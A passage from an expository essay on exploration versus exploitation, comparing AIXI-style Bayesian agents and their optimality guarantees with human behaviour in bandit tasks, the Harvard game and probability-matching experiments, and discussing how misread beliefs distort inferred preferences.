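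The proof gives little reason to think that such a prior is complicated enough to be excluded by a rule favouring simple machines. With ε at one tenth, the dogmatic machine can run any program written for the ordinary machine with only four extra bits. Translation in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that description can be as short as "always run slowly". Leike and Hutter add that any limit on the length of translations needs a reference machine to measure from, and the choice of that machine is also arbitrary.

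The problem arises even when the whole mixture isn't available as a single hypothesis. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a twin that is identical as long as the agent obeys, but punishes the agent for ever if it disobeys. The prior gives each twin far more weight than the original.

These results undermine most of the older claims for AIXI. In 2012, Hutter cited a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Three years later, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even a printer who never switches on her press is Pareto optimal, because some computable environment rewards exactly that. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. AIXI is best on average under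 its own prior, but almost any policy is close to best under a suitable prior. AIXI therefore makes no definite predictions about people until someone has chosen the prior.

### Asymptotic optimality

We might still hope that AIXI, given a reasonable prior, would eventually do as well as an informed planner. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this hope. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of some class,

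V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history h grows. V(h) is the value of continuing with π from that point, and V*(h) is the value that an informed planner could get from the same point. In weak asymptotic optimality, only the average of this gap over the agent's life has to go to zero, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and that his result covers every Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior. His proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This failure is more serious than the one with dogmatic priors, because it doesn't require a contrived machine. Genewein and colleagues describe the stopping as natural, because AIXI explores when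 it expects the information to bring enough reward later and stops once it is sufficiently certain. But an agent can be sufficiently certain by its own calculation and still be missing something valuable.

Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no agent with a deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in every computable environment, at least when future rewards are discounted by a computable rule. Their proof uses two buttons, "up" and "down". Pressing up always gives a reward of 1/2, and pressing down gives nothing. Suppose each step counts 5 per cent less than the one before, so that the next six steps make up a little over a quarter of the total weight the agent gives to future rewards. An agent that kept returning to runs of six down presses would keep losing a noticeable part of the available value, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making such runs after some time T.

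A second environment is identical except that, after T, pressing down six times in a row makes every further down press earn a reward of 1. The agent never does this, so it sees no difference between the two environments. It keeps pressing up, which is worth 0.5, although pressing down from then on would be worth about 0.74. To succeed in the first environment, the agent has to stop trying the sequence it would need to succeed in the second.

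Leike and Hutter mention one less varied class of environments in which a Bayesian planner does become strongly optimal. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent also looks further ahead as time passes. If every mistake is reversible and the future counts for more and more, exploring eventually becomes worthwhile. These conditions may describe a printer with a repairable press and a long career, but they are a bad description of choosing a spouse.

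### Added exploration and its price

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good exploration component can alleviate the problem. One candidate is Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to agents like AIXI in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent picks an environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its current weight. It follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then picks again.

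The frightened printer would no longer be stuck. She has a one in eleven chance of picking the hypothesis that high speed is safe each time she chooses, and when she picks it, she runs the press fast for a while. If the press is sound, the first fast run refutes the dogma and she earns an extra £3 a job on average from then on, but if the dogma is true, running fast wrecks the press.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent and an informed planner goes to zero in any countable class of environments that includes the true one. They also study regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best informed policy. If the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions, the average regret per step goes to zero. The agent is not strongly optimal, because no matter how long it runs, it still occasionally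 picks a wrong environment and commits to a bad plan for a whole stretch.

Thompson sampling can also explore too much. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, an agent has 100 pulls on 101 levers. The first lever always pays 99p, one of the others always pays £1, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first lever and earns £1 less in total than if it had known which lever was best. An agent using Thompson sampling always acts as if it knew which lever pays £1, so it tries about fifty levers on average before finding the right one, and loses about £50. With only 100 pulls, AIXI's kind of caution is more sensible.

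Other repairs direct exploration towards what the agent has left to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent called Inq that normally acts like AIXI but sometimes goes on an "expedition", a series of actions chosen to change its weights as much as possible. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step. Inq starts with limited uncertainty, so the expected learning runs out and its exploration fades.

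Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided that it doesn't become more and more farsighted. This doesn't contradict the proof with the two buttons, because Inq acts partly at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops for good, so there is no time T after which a hidden reward is certain to stay undiscovered. Cohen and colleagues call Inq's inquisitiveness a very human way to gather information, but they offer this as an observation and test Inq only in simulated grids.

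Simpler random exploration gives a weaker guarantee. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) modifies Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts the value of its own future actions, to choose at random in a fixed share of steps. The agent becomes close to optimal but never fully optimal, because the random steps keep lowering its reward. According to the same paper, an earlier proof for Self-AIXI without added exploration relied on unjustified assumptions.

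All these guarantees share a weakness because their definition of optimality compares the agent with an informed planner who starts from the agent's present position, however bad that is. Once the printer has permanently wrecked her press, an informed planner in her shop could earn nothing either, so the gap between them is zero and she counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap, because it might contain treasure.

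Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent can never guarantee itself nearly perfect rewards for ever. Under this assumption, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability one, either bring about any given event or eventually have no recognisable chance of doing so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, it ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. They prove a similar result for weak optimality.

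This makes it hard to see asymptotic optimality as a requirement of rationality. Most people never find out what happens if they drink bleach, and nobody considers them irrational for it. AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal is therefore weaker evidence against it than its dependence on the prior. A sensible person avoids bleach out of the same caution that makes the dogmatic printer avoid high speed, and the two cases differ only in the prior.

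Cohen and colleagues propose a safer kind of exploration, in which a mentor who knows the environment better explores for the agent. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and does so less and less often. A new printer does much the same when she lets the foreman run the first fast job. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) shows that, for a similar agent, the expected number of exploratory steps under a mentor in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, which is a shrinking share of the total. Mentee's guarantee is weaker than Inq's. In the long run it does at least as well as its mentor, but the mentor may never have tried the best speed either.

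## Exploration: how learners choose and how people do

A learner sometimes explores, taking an action that it expects to bring less immediate reward than another, because the result will help it choose better later. A very small game is enough to show why exploration can be rational.

An agent gets two presses and chooses between buttons A and B each time. Each press pays £1 or nothing. The agent knows that A has a 55 per cent chance of paying. B's chance is fixed but unknown, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first press of B is therefore worth 50p on average, compared with 55p for A.

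Pressing A twice is worth £1.10. The agent could instead try B first and keep it only if it pays. With this prior, a button that has paid s times in n presses has an estimated chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of paying next time. One success therefore raises B's estimated chance to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. After a success the agent presses B again, which is worth about 66.7p. After a failure it moves to A, which is worth 55p. The plan as a whole is worth

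50p + ½ × 66.7p + ½ × 55p = 110.8p

so a rational learner tries B first, even though it expects to lose 5p on that press.

An informed planner knows B's chance from the start. If the chance is 60 per cent, it presses B twice, and a failure on the first press doesn't change its mind. If the chance is 40 per cent, it never touches B. It would not give up 5p for a fact it already has. (A planner that cannot see the current state may pay to find out about that. The printer might stop to check whether her rollers are hot, but she wouldn't run a job to find out how often hot rollers jam.)

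Suppose B's true chance is 40 per cent. The learner's first press is worth 40p on average. Its second is worth 49p, because it stays with B 40 per cent of the time and otherwise moves to A. The learner averages 89p in total and the planner £1.10, so the learner's regret is 21p, although it made no reasoning error. If B's true chance were 80 per cent, the learner would average £1.55 and the planner £1.60, while someone who never tried B would still average £1.10.

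Whether the learner should try B depends on how many presses remain. With one press left, it should choose B only if A's chance is below 50 per cent. With two presses the cut-off is 55.6 per cent, and with three it is about 59 per cent, because the learner can use what it finds out about B more than once. An informed planner would choose the same button at every stage. Psychologists can use this difference to test whether people explore.

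### The value of information

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about information in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. In symbols,

Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Here e is a possible result, a is an action, and EU(a | e) is the action's expected utility after the agent has updated on e. Both sums run over all possible results. On the right, the agent has to pick one action for all of them, while on the left it can pick a different action for each. It could still pick the same action every time, so having the choice cannot lower its expected utility. If some result would lead it to a better choice, it expects to gain.

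With only one press, the agent would choose A, for an expected 55p. If it could first watch a free demonstration of B, it would press B after a success, expecting 66.7p, and A after a failure, expecting 55p. Each outcome is equally likely, so the agent would expect 60.8p on average, which makes the demonstration worth 5.8p. In the game with two presses, the first press of B gives the same information but costs 5p in expected winnings, so the net gain from exploring is 0.8p. If A's chance of success had been 70 per cent, even a successful demonstration would not have moved the agent to B, and the information would have been worth nothing.

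Good's proof assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and act on the result. Its guarantee also applies only to expected earnings calculated from the agent's own prior. If B's true chance is 40 per cent, watching the demonstration lowers the agent's expected earnings from 55p to 49p, because it sometimes sends the agent to the worse button. Getting most information also requires giving something up. AIXI uses its own prior to judge whether the information is worth that sacrifice, so it can stop exploring before it finds a better option.

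### Four options and fifteen choices

Psychologists study exploration with bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2008), 451 people at the University of Amsterdam each played twenty games. In each game they chose fifteen times among four options. Each option had a fixed but hidden chance of giving a reward, usually near one half. The screen showed how many times each option had and had not given a reward so far, so players didn't have to remember the results.

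The optimal learner for this game plans like the agent with two buttons. It starts with α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures for each option, and after s real successes and f real failures it estimates the option's chance as

(s + α) / (s + f + α + β)

When α and β both equal one, this is the rule for button B. The learner then works backwards from the fifteenth choice, and the calculation is manageable because the game has only 35,876 distinct positions.

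A player's prior beliefs about how good the options are can change which choice is best. Steyvers and colleagues describe a game of ten choices among four options, with two choices left. The first option hasn't been tried, the second has paid once in two tries, the third has paid twice in five, and the fourth has failed on its only try. A player who expects most options to be good should try the first, and one who expects most to be bad should stay with the third. For some priors in between, the second is best, but the fourth is never best. So someone who seems to explore too much may just expect most options to be good.

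Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated α and β separately for each person, and compared the optimal learner with three simpler rules:

- guessing at random;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a reward and switches to another option at random after a failure;
- success ratio, which picks the option with the highest value of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

Each rule except guessing allowed for occasional slips. Win-stay, lose-shift best fit about half of the participants. Most of the others split fairly evenly between success ratio and the optimal learner, and very few appeared to be guessing.

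In the two-button game, someone who starts with B and follows win-stay, lose-shift does exactly what the optimal learner does. Over fifteen choices the rule is much worse, because it drops an option after one failure even if that option has succeeded nine times out of ten. The people whose choices fit this rule could see the full record, so poor memory is not a good explanation for their choices.

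The success ratio is more interesting for the comparison with AIXI because its formula gives exactly the same estimate as a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior. But a person who follows this rule doesn't plan. They pick whichever option looks best for the next choice and never try a worse-looking one to gain information. On this reading, roughly half of the participants learned in something like a Bayesian way, and about half of those also planned their exploration.

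On average, people earned less than the optimal learner and more than random choosers, though their earnings overlapped heavily with both. To find out where people lost reward, Steyvers and colleagues calculated what an optimal choice would have earned from each position a participant reached. It would have earned nearly as much as an optimal learner playing its own game, which suggests that people made many small mistakes rather than one large early mistake. Participants whose choices gave more support to the optimal model also tended to score higher on intelligence tests, but the correlations were only about 0.15.

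These results compare only four rules, and the best of them may still describe people poorly. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* tested a wider set of models on a bandit task and found that an intermediate one did best, predicting individual choices better than the optimal Bayesian learner did. The model combines a Bayesian learner that gradually discounts old results with a partly short-sighted rule called Knowledge Gradient, which values a choice as though it were the last one from which the player could learn anything. Forgetting makes sense if the options might change, but it throws away good evidence if they are fixed. People may have picked up the habit in a world where things do change, although a good fit to their choices can't establish that.

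### Directed and random exploration

Exploration can be directed or random. A directed explorer rates an option more highly because she knows little about it. A random explorer usually picks the option that looks best but is inconsistent and sometimes tries others. The optimal learner with two buttons is a directed explorer. It tries B because it is uncertain about B, and its choice involves no randomness.

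The first well-known attempt to separate the two kinds of exploration found only the random kind. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, had fourteen people choose repeatedly among four slot machines while in a brain scanner. The machines' average payoffs drifted, so a machine that had been poor might have become the best, and players could find out only by trying it. Eleven of the fourteen said afterwards that they had sometimes tried different machines to see which was paying most.

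Daw and colleagues compared three models that learned in the same way but used different rules for choosing. The first usually picked the machine that looked best and occasionally picked at random. The second, called softmax, chose machines with probabilities that depended on their estimated payoffs, so it often tried one that looked nearly as good as the best and rarely tried one that looked much worse. The third added a bonus for uncertainty to softmax. Softmax fit people's choices clearly better than the first rule did, and adding the bonus didn't improve the fit, since its best-fitting size was negligible.

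This seems to count against the optimal learner as a model of people, because optimal play in some simpler bandit problems includes such a bonus. Nobody can compute the optimal strategy for drifting machines like these. But the experiment could not easily distinguish players seeking information from players choosing erratically. People return to machines that pay well, so they know least about the ones that seemed bad, and both kinds of player end up choosing machines that look worse and are less familiar. Daw and colleagues also counted any choice of a machine that their model ranked below the best as exploratory. These made up 1,515 of the 4,161 choices, and some may have been mistakes.

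In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by controlling what people knew before they chose. In their "horizon task", a player chooses between two machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payoffs vary around a fixed average, and one average is higher. The experimenter dictates the first four plays. In some games the player has to try one machine once and the other three times, and in others she tries each twice. She then makes either one free choice or six. The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games, because up to then both have given her the same kind of evidence.

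An informed planner would pick the better machine in both games. A learner with only one choice left has no use for information, but one with six choices should be more willing to try the machine it has seen once. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, describe the choices with the formula

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / (√2·σ)))

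ΔR is the difference between the average payoffs the player has seen, left minus right. ΔI is +1 if the left machine is less familiar, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if she has tried both equally often. B measures any general preference for the left. A, the information bonus, and σ, the noise in her decision, are the two important quantities. If A is 5 and B is zero, she is equally likely to pick either machine when the less familiar one has averaged 5 points less.

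Both quantities rose when people had six choices instead of one. The increase in A is directed exploration. The theory of the optimal learner predicts that A will increase, but no model of these players as informed planners does, because the number of choices left doesn't affect which machine is better.

The increase in σ is harder to defend. When the player has tried each machine twice, both are equally informative, so an optimal learner should pick the one with the higher average so far. People with six choices left picked the machine with the lower average more often than people with one choice left. This is a waste by the optimal learner's standard, but it may still be a reasonable habit. Feng and colleagues point out that perfect exploration means averaging over all possible futures, which they think no brain can do. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational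 noise in explore-exploit decisions*, random exploration can come close to optimal performance if the player gets the amount of noise right.

The extra noise might also arise because people with more choices ahead care less about each one and decide hastily. Feng and colleagues tested this with response times. In their model, a person accumulates evidence for each machine until it reaches a threshold, and her choices become more erratic if she lowers the threshold or if the difference in payoffs affects the evidence less. Both changed with the number of choices left, but the second had by far the larger effect, so haste explains little of the extra noise.

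The horizon task shows that people adjust their exploration to its value, at least roughly. But the task is also fairly easy, because the machines' payoffs, unlike those in the Harvard game, never depend on the player's earlier choices, and no single choice can do much damage.

### Caution after a large penalty

Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani (2011), in *A Comparison of Human and Agent Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*, used tasks where one choice could lose many points. In the first, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other door wins 10. The player can also give up 1 point to listen, which gives the tiger's true position 85 per cent of the time.

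Opening a door blindly scores −45 points on average. The average rises to −6.5 after one report of the tiger's position and to about +6.7 after two matching reports, so a planner who knew the probabilities would never open a door after only one report. The participants, eight people from Cambridge's engineering department, did not know the probabilities and had to discover that listening was useful but unreliable. They played long versions of the tasks, with 3,000 moves in this one, and three learning algorithms beat them both during learning and at the end.

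In the second task, players moved around a small grid with a prize of 10 points in one square and a penalty of 100 in another. The algorithms and the people did about equally well overall, but one algorithm, RMAX, scored higher than the people while learning. RMAX assumes that anything it has not yet tried will bring a high reward, so it goes everywhere. The participants said in interviews that they had become much more cautious after hitting the penalty, and Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani suspect that this caution explains why they scored lower than RMAX.

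Eight people and their recollections are weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, these players made a milder version of the frightened printer's mistake by avoiding places they might have learned were safe. The penalty in the grid only sent them back to a random square, with hundreds of moves still to play, so they lost a lot by being cautious, though the same caution will often be wise outside a laboratory.

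### Choices from description and from experience

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, also compared people who knew the probabilities with people who had to find them out. One group read all the payoffs and probabilities for each pair of gambles, which is what an informed planner would know. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press drew a sample payoff from one of the gambles, and people could press as often as they liked, for free, before making one choice that counted.

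One pair offered 3 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 32. Among the people who read the description, 48 per cent took the gamble, compared with 20 per cent of those who sampled. Another pair offered 3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4, and 36 per cent of the readers took the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of the samplers. In both cases the samplers chose as if the rarer outcome, whether the prize of 32 or the chance of getting nothing, mattered less to them than to the readers. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

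A planner that knew the true probabilities would make the same choice in both groups, and so would a learner that had sampled for long enough. But these learners drew a median of only 15 times across both buttons, or about seven times from each. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble that pays 32 has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the prize, and if she never sees it, taking the certain 3 is sensible.

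But missing the prize can't fully explain people's choices. If everyone had drawn seven times and trusted the average, the 52 per cent who saw a 32 should have taken the gamble, since even one 32 in seven draws gives an average above 4.5. Only 20 per cent took it. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to later draws, which effectively makes a small sample even smaller.

Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig pooled later work of this kind in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found a reliable gap, whose size depended on the kind of problem. The largest cause was small samples. People who could stop sampling whenever they liked usually stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. A gap remained even when people's samples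 closely matched the true probabilities, so part of it comes from how people use the evidence, which the learner model alone doesn't explain.

Stopping so early doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies to free information. The draws cost no money and could have changed the choice, but they took time. In the first pair the gamble is worth 3.2 on average, so somebody who wrongly takes the certain 3 loses only 0.2. It would take thousands of draws to tell the two apart reliably, and few people would press a button that long for so little.

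### Models trained on human choices

All the models so far began with an idea about how people choose. Recent work instead fits a flexible model to large numbers of human choices and examines its predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the largest example, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained them on text records of 160 psychological experiments, which contain more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Many of these choices come from bandit problems, including the horizon task.

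Centaur takes the instructions for an experiment and a person's choices so far, and assigns a probability to each choice she might make next. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave more probability to what people did. Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialised cognitive models scored 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared.

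Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the horizon task, feeding its own choices back to it. It averaged 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 of human players, and showed a similar amount of directed exploration. They then tested it on a version with three machines, although its training data contained no experiments with exactly three. Centaur's prediction error was 0.42 and the cognitive model's was 0.98, compared with about 1.10 for random guessing. The cognitive model did only a little better than guessing, which partly explains the size of Centaur's lead.

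These results matter for the choice between a planner and a learner because they show how much regularity in human behaviour the classical models miss. An optimal learner that predicts better than a planner may still miss much that is predictable. The results don't identify what is missing. None of Centaur's 70 billion parameters is labelled as a prior or an information bonus, so researchers have to infer such quantities by analysing its choices, as they do with people.

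Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this objection in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025), arguing that the model's good predictions don't come from working as a human mind does. In their tests it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and a model of human memory should fail where human memory fails. Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised a different worry that year after replacing the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers that suited the original task. If it can predict people's choices without following the instructions they were given, it may rely on patterns in the data that have little to do with why they chose.

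Binz and colleagues can fairly reply that Centaur kept its lead when they tested it on new people, a new cover story and altered tasks. That makes it a strong candidate for predicting behavior. The criticisms are about how well it explains behavior, and they seem right to methodologists who want a model to fail in the ways people do.

In *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024, final version 2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar tried to predict behaviour better while still being able to explain it. They argue that Bayesian and reinforcement-learning models are easy to interpret but often have too few parameters to capture real behaviour. They instead use a neural network with one to four units. Each unit holds one number that changes after every choice and reward, and the network uses these numbers to predict the next choice.

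A standard learning rule moves its estimate of an option a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest reward. A small network fitted to the data can instead learn a fraction that depends on what the person already prefers, or that differs between rewards and failures. If the network has only one unit, a researcher can graph the whole strategy by plotting the unit's next value against its present one for each possible result.

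Mattar (2025) reported that across six reward-learning tasks these networks predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than dozens of classical models, and that networks with two to four units often did best. This is surprising because it suggests that somebody playing a simple bandit game tracks only a few quantities. An optimal learner in the Amsterdam experiment has to track eight counts and the number of choices left.

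Even a tiny network has more adjustable weights than most classical models, so fitting it takes many choices from each individual. Nobody knows whether a few units would be enough to model how people take out a mortgage or learn a trade. A graph of a strategy also doesn't explain why a person uses it. Someone who switches after one failure might have a prior that options often go bad, or might never have thought about priors at all.

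## Judging people as if they knew what the observer knows

Experimenters who design a game know what each button pays, but the players don't. If the experimenters score players against the best possible play, they are using an informed planner as the standard, so a player who reasoned well from poor evidence can look irrational. We can make the same mistake outside the laboratory when we infer what people want from what they choose.

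### The Harvard game

In the Harvard game, a player chooses repeatedly between two buttons. One always has the better chance of giving a reward on the next press, but pressing it lowers the chances of both buttons later. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein used games like this to test his theory of melioration, which holds that people and animals increasingly choose whatever has recently given rewards at the higher rate, and ignore how their choices affect later rewards. Pigeons and most people play such games badly. Herrnstein speculated that people always meliorate, and are rational only when melioration happens to lead to the rational choice.

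Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, ran a version with twelve undergraduates. Each student made 800 choices in about 45 minutes, and each choice paid 2 cents or nothing. If n is the number of times the student pressed the better button in her last ten choices, the chances of a reward were

P(reward from the better button) = 2/3 × n/10

P(reward from the tempting button) = 1/3 + 2/3 × n/10

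The tempting button is always 33 percentage points more likely to pay than the better one. After ten presses of the better button, the tempting button has a 100% chance of paying and the better one has a 67% chance. After ten presses of the tempting button, those chances are 33% and 0%.

Pressing the better button earns a third of a reward less on average straight away. But it raises the chance of a reward by 1/15 on each of the next ten presses, whichever buttons are chosen, which adds up to two-thirds of a reward. An informed planner would therefore press the better button until about five presses from the end, when too few presses remain to make up the loss.

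A student who always pressed the better button would expect to earn $10.67, one who always pressed the tempting button $5.33, and one who tossed a coin before every press about $8. The twelve students averaged $7.72, and individual earnings ranged from $6.42 to $9.92. Seven favoured the tempting button by more than chance could explain, and three favoured the better one. The group as a whole did not improve significantly during the session.

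### What the players could have learned

Sims and colleagues told the students only that their earnings depended on their choices and would be between about $5 and $11. To find out what a student could reasonably have believed, they built a Bayesian learner and gave it each student's sequence of choices and rewards.

The learner doesn't know how many past choices matter, so it starts by giving equal weight to every number from zero to ten. If ten matter, there are 1,024 possible sequences of recent choices. Only the count n matters, so these sequences amount to eleven different situations, but the learner doesn't know which sequences are equivalent. Its prior allows any grouping of the sequences, but makes a new sequence likely to belong to an existing group. Within each group, the learner estimates each button's chance of paying, initially treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

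The learner then predicts how well various strategies would do over the next 100 presses, from always pressing the tempting button to always pressing the better one. For about half of the students, the learner after 400 presses ranked always pressing the tempting button highest and always pressing the better button lowest.

It did so because the simplest hypothesis is that each button has a fixed chance of paying, regardless of past choices. That hypothesis had the most weight for roughly the first 200 presses. Suppose a student has pressed the two buttons about equally often, so n has usually been near five. The better button has then paid about a third of the time and the tempting one about two-thirds. If those chances were fixed, she would earn most by always pressing the tempting button. But once she did, its chance of paying would fall to a third.

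The evidence against fixed chances is weak. When someone presses at random, n stays between three and seven about 89 per cent of the time, and over that range the tempting button's chance of paying only goes from 53 to 80 per cent. To notice the change, she would have to sort hundreds of wins and losses by n, which nobody had told her to track.

The learner also predicted differences between students. Those whose evidence was more favourable to the better button tended to press it more over the next 100 choices, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the session. The students who pressed it least and most had both made close to the best choices by the learner's measure, given what each had seen. Sims and colleagues conclude that many supposed cases of irrational choice under risk are rational choices under uncertainty, in Knight's sense of those terms.

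### Doubts about the defence

This argument risks being circular, because the students' own choices determined what they saw, and a student who never stayed with the better button couldn't find out what it could do. Sims and colleagues therefore had the learner make its own choices in 24 simulated runs of the game, and it also came to favour the tempting button. When they made it press at random instead, it needed more than 20,000 presses to identify the better strategy, which would take a student close to 24 hours. Making it press the better button three-quarters of the time didn't help, because the occasional press of the tempting button was then usually rewarded.

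The learner learned much faster when it repeated its last choice three times out of four, which produces long runs on one button. It then understood the game within about as many presses as the students had. So someone who played in runs could learn the game. Thirty presses of one button followed by thirty of the other would usually be enough. In the last twenty presses of each run, the better button would pay about thirteen times and the tempting one about seven.

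Sims and colleagues reply that nothing in the game suggests playing in runs. That seems only partly right. The students knew they could earn $11, so a student on course for $6 or $7 had reason to suspect that she was missing something. An agent that values information, as AIXI does, might have used sixty of its 800 presses to find out what. The simulated learner did not value information in this way. It chose whichever strategy looked best, with a little randomness.

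Sims and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people explored well, and say that computing the optimal way to explore this game is infeasible. Their analysis therefore defends the students' beliefs better than it defends how the students formed them.

The researchers also chose the learner's prior, and to keep it unbiased they gave no special weight to the possibility that rewards rise steadily with a count. People seem to expect such relationships, which would have helped them here. A learner that shared this expectation might have found the better button sooner, and the students would then look less rational. Sims and colleagues partly checked this by telling a learner that the count mattered, but not how far back it went. It still needed several thousand presses to get close to the true rule. Twelve students from one university are also too few to show how common rational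 melioration is.

In several earlier studies, players did better when experimenters gave them hints or more information about how the rewards worked, but in every study they still pressed the tempting button sometimes. Warry and colleagues suspected in 1999 that people have a basic tendency to take an immediate reward at least occasionally, even when they know better. People recovering from drug addiction press the tempting button more than others do, and so do people who score high on a test of impulsiveness. Sims and colleagues suggest that impulsive people may just switch buttons more often and so learn less, but they have not tested this.

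Other results are harder to explain by impatience. Players do better when indicator lights show the current value of n, and when the rewards depend on fewer past choices. The Bayesian learner also does better with the lights, and in simulations it learned about a hundred times faster when only the last five choices counted. A player who cared only about the next reward would have no use for the lights, because the tempting button gives the larger immediate reward whatever they show. Ignorance probably explains a large part of melioration in this game, and temptation some of the rest. Sims and colleagues point out that this does not excuse a smoker who knows the risks.

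### Probability matching and the hot stove effect

Psychologists have found a similar puzzle in a simpler task, where people guess which of two lights will come on next. Suppose the left light comes on 70 per cent of the time, at random. Someone who always guesses left is correct 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70 per cent of turns and right on about 30, a pattern called probability matching. They are correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

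The experimenter knows that the sequence is random, but the player may be looking for a pattern. Any pattern that fits what she has seen makes the right-hand light come on about 30 per cent of the time, so someone who tries one pattern after another will end up matching. In 2008 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler reported evidence for this. People who matched when the sequence was random were more likely to find a pattern when the experimenters introduced one.

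Searching for patterns excuses matching less than it seems to. The player sees which light comes on whatever she guesses, so guessing the right-hand light teaches her nothing extra, and she should guess it only when she thinks it is the more probable one on that turn. She can look for patterns while guessing left. Her excuse also weakens with time, because someone who is still matching after a thousand turns has seen many patterns fail. By Solomonoff's bound, even AIXI's forecast for a random sequence would settle near 70 per cent for the left-hand light, and it would guess left almost every time.

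In the lights task, players see the evidence whatever they do, but when people learn only about the options they choose, a bad start can leave them with a lasting mistake. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose one button always pays 50p, and another pays £1.20 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 60p. A group of people who don't mind risk try the second button once, and from then on each presses the button with the higher average so far. Half of them get nothing the first time and never go back. Another eighth win once, lose twice and give up, because their average has fallen to 40p. After three presses, five-eighths have abandoned the better button for good. More presses would correct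 their low estimate, as they do for people who overrate the button, but these people have stopped pressing it.

An observer who knew the true payoffs, and assumed that the players knew them too, would conclude that most of the players dislike risk, though none of them do. As in the game with buttons A and B, whether the players are making a mistake depends on how many presses they have left. The printer with the dogmatic prior and the cautious players in the Cambridge grid had a similar problem, but here a rule that uses only past averages is enough to cause it, without a strange prior or a large penalty.

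### Inferring what people want

Economists and computer scientists often infer people's preferences from their choices. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that a person knows her options and picks the best one apart from occasional slips, so whatever she chooses most often must be what she likes most.

Suppose the observer knows that the printer's press is sound, so high speed is worth £19 a job and low speed £16. After one jam, he sees her running it slowly. If he assumes that she knows what he knows, he has to conclude that she is willing to give up £3 a job for something else about slow running, perhaps the quiet. He would be mistaking a belief for a preference, because she cares only about money and thinks high speed is worth only £15.67 a job.

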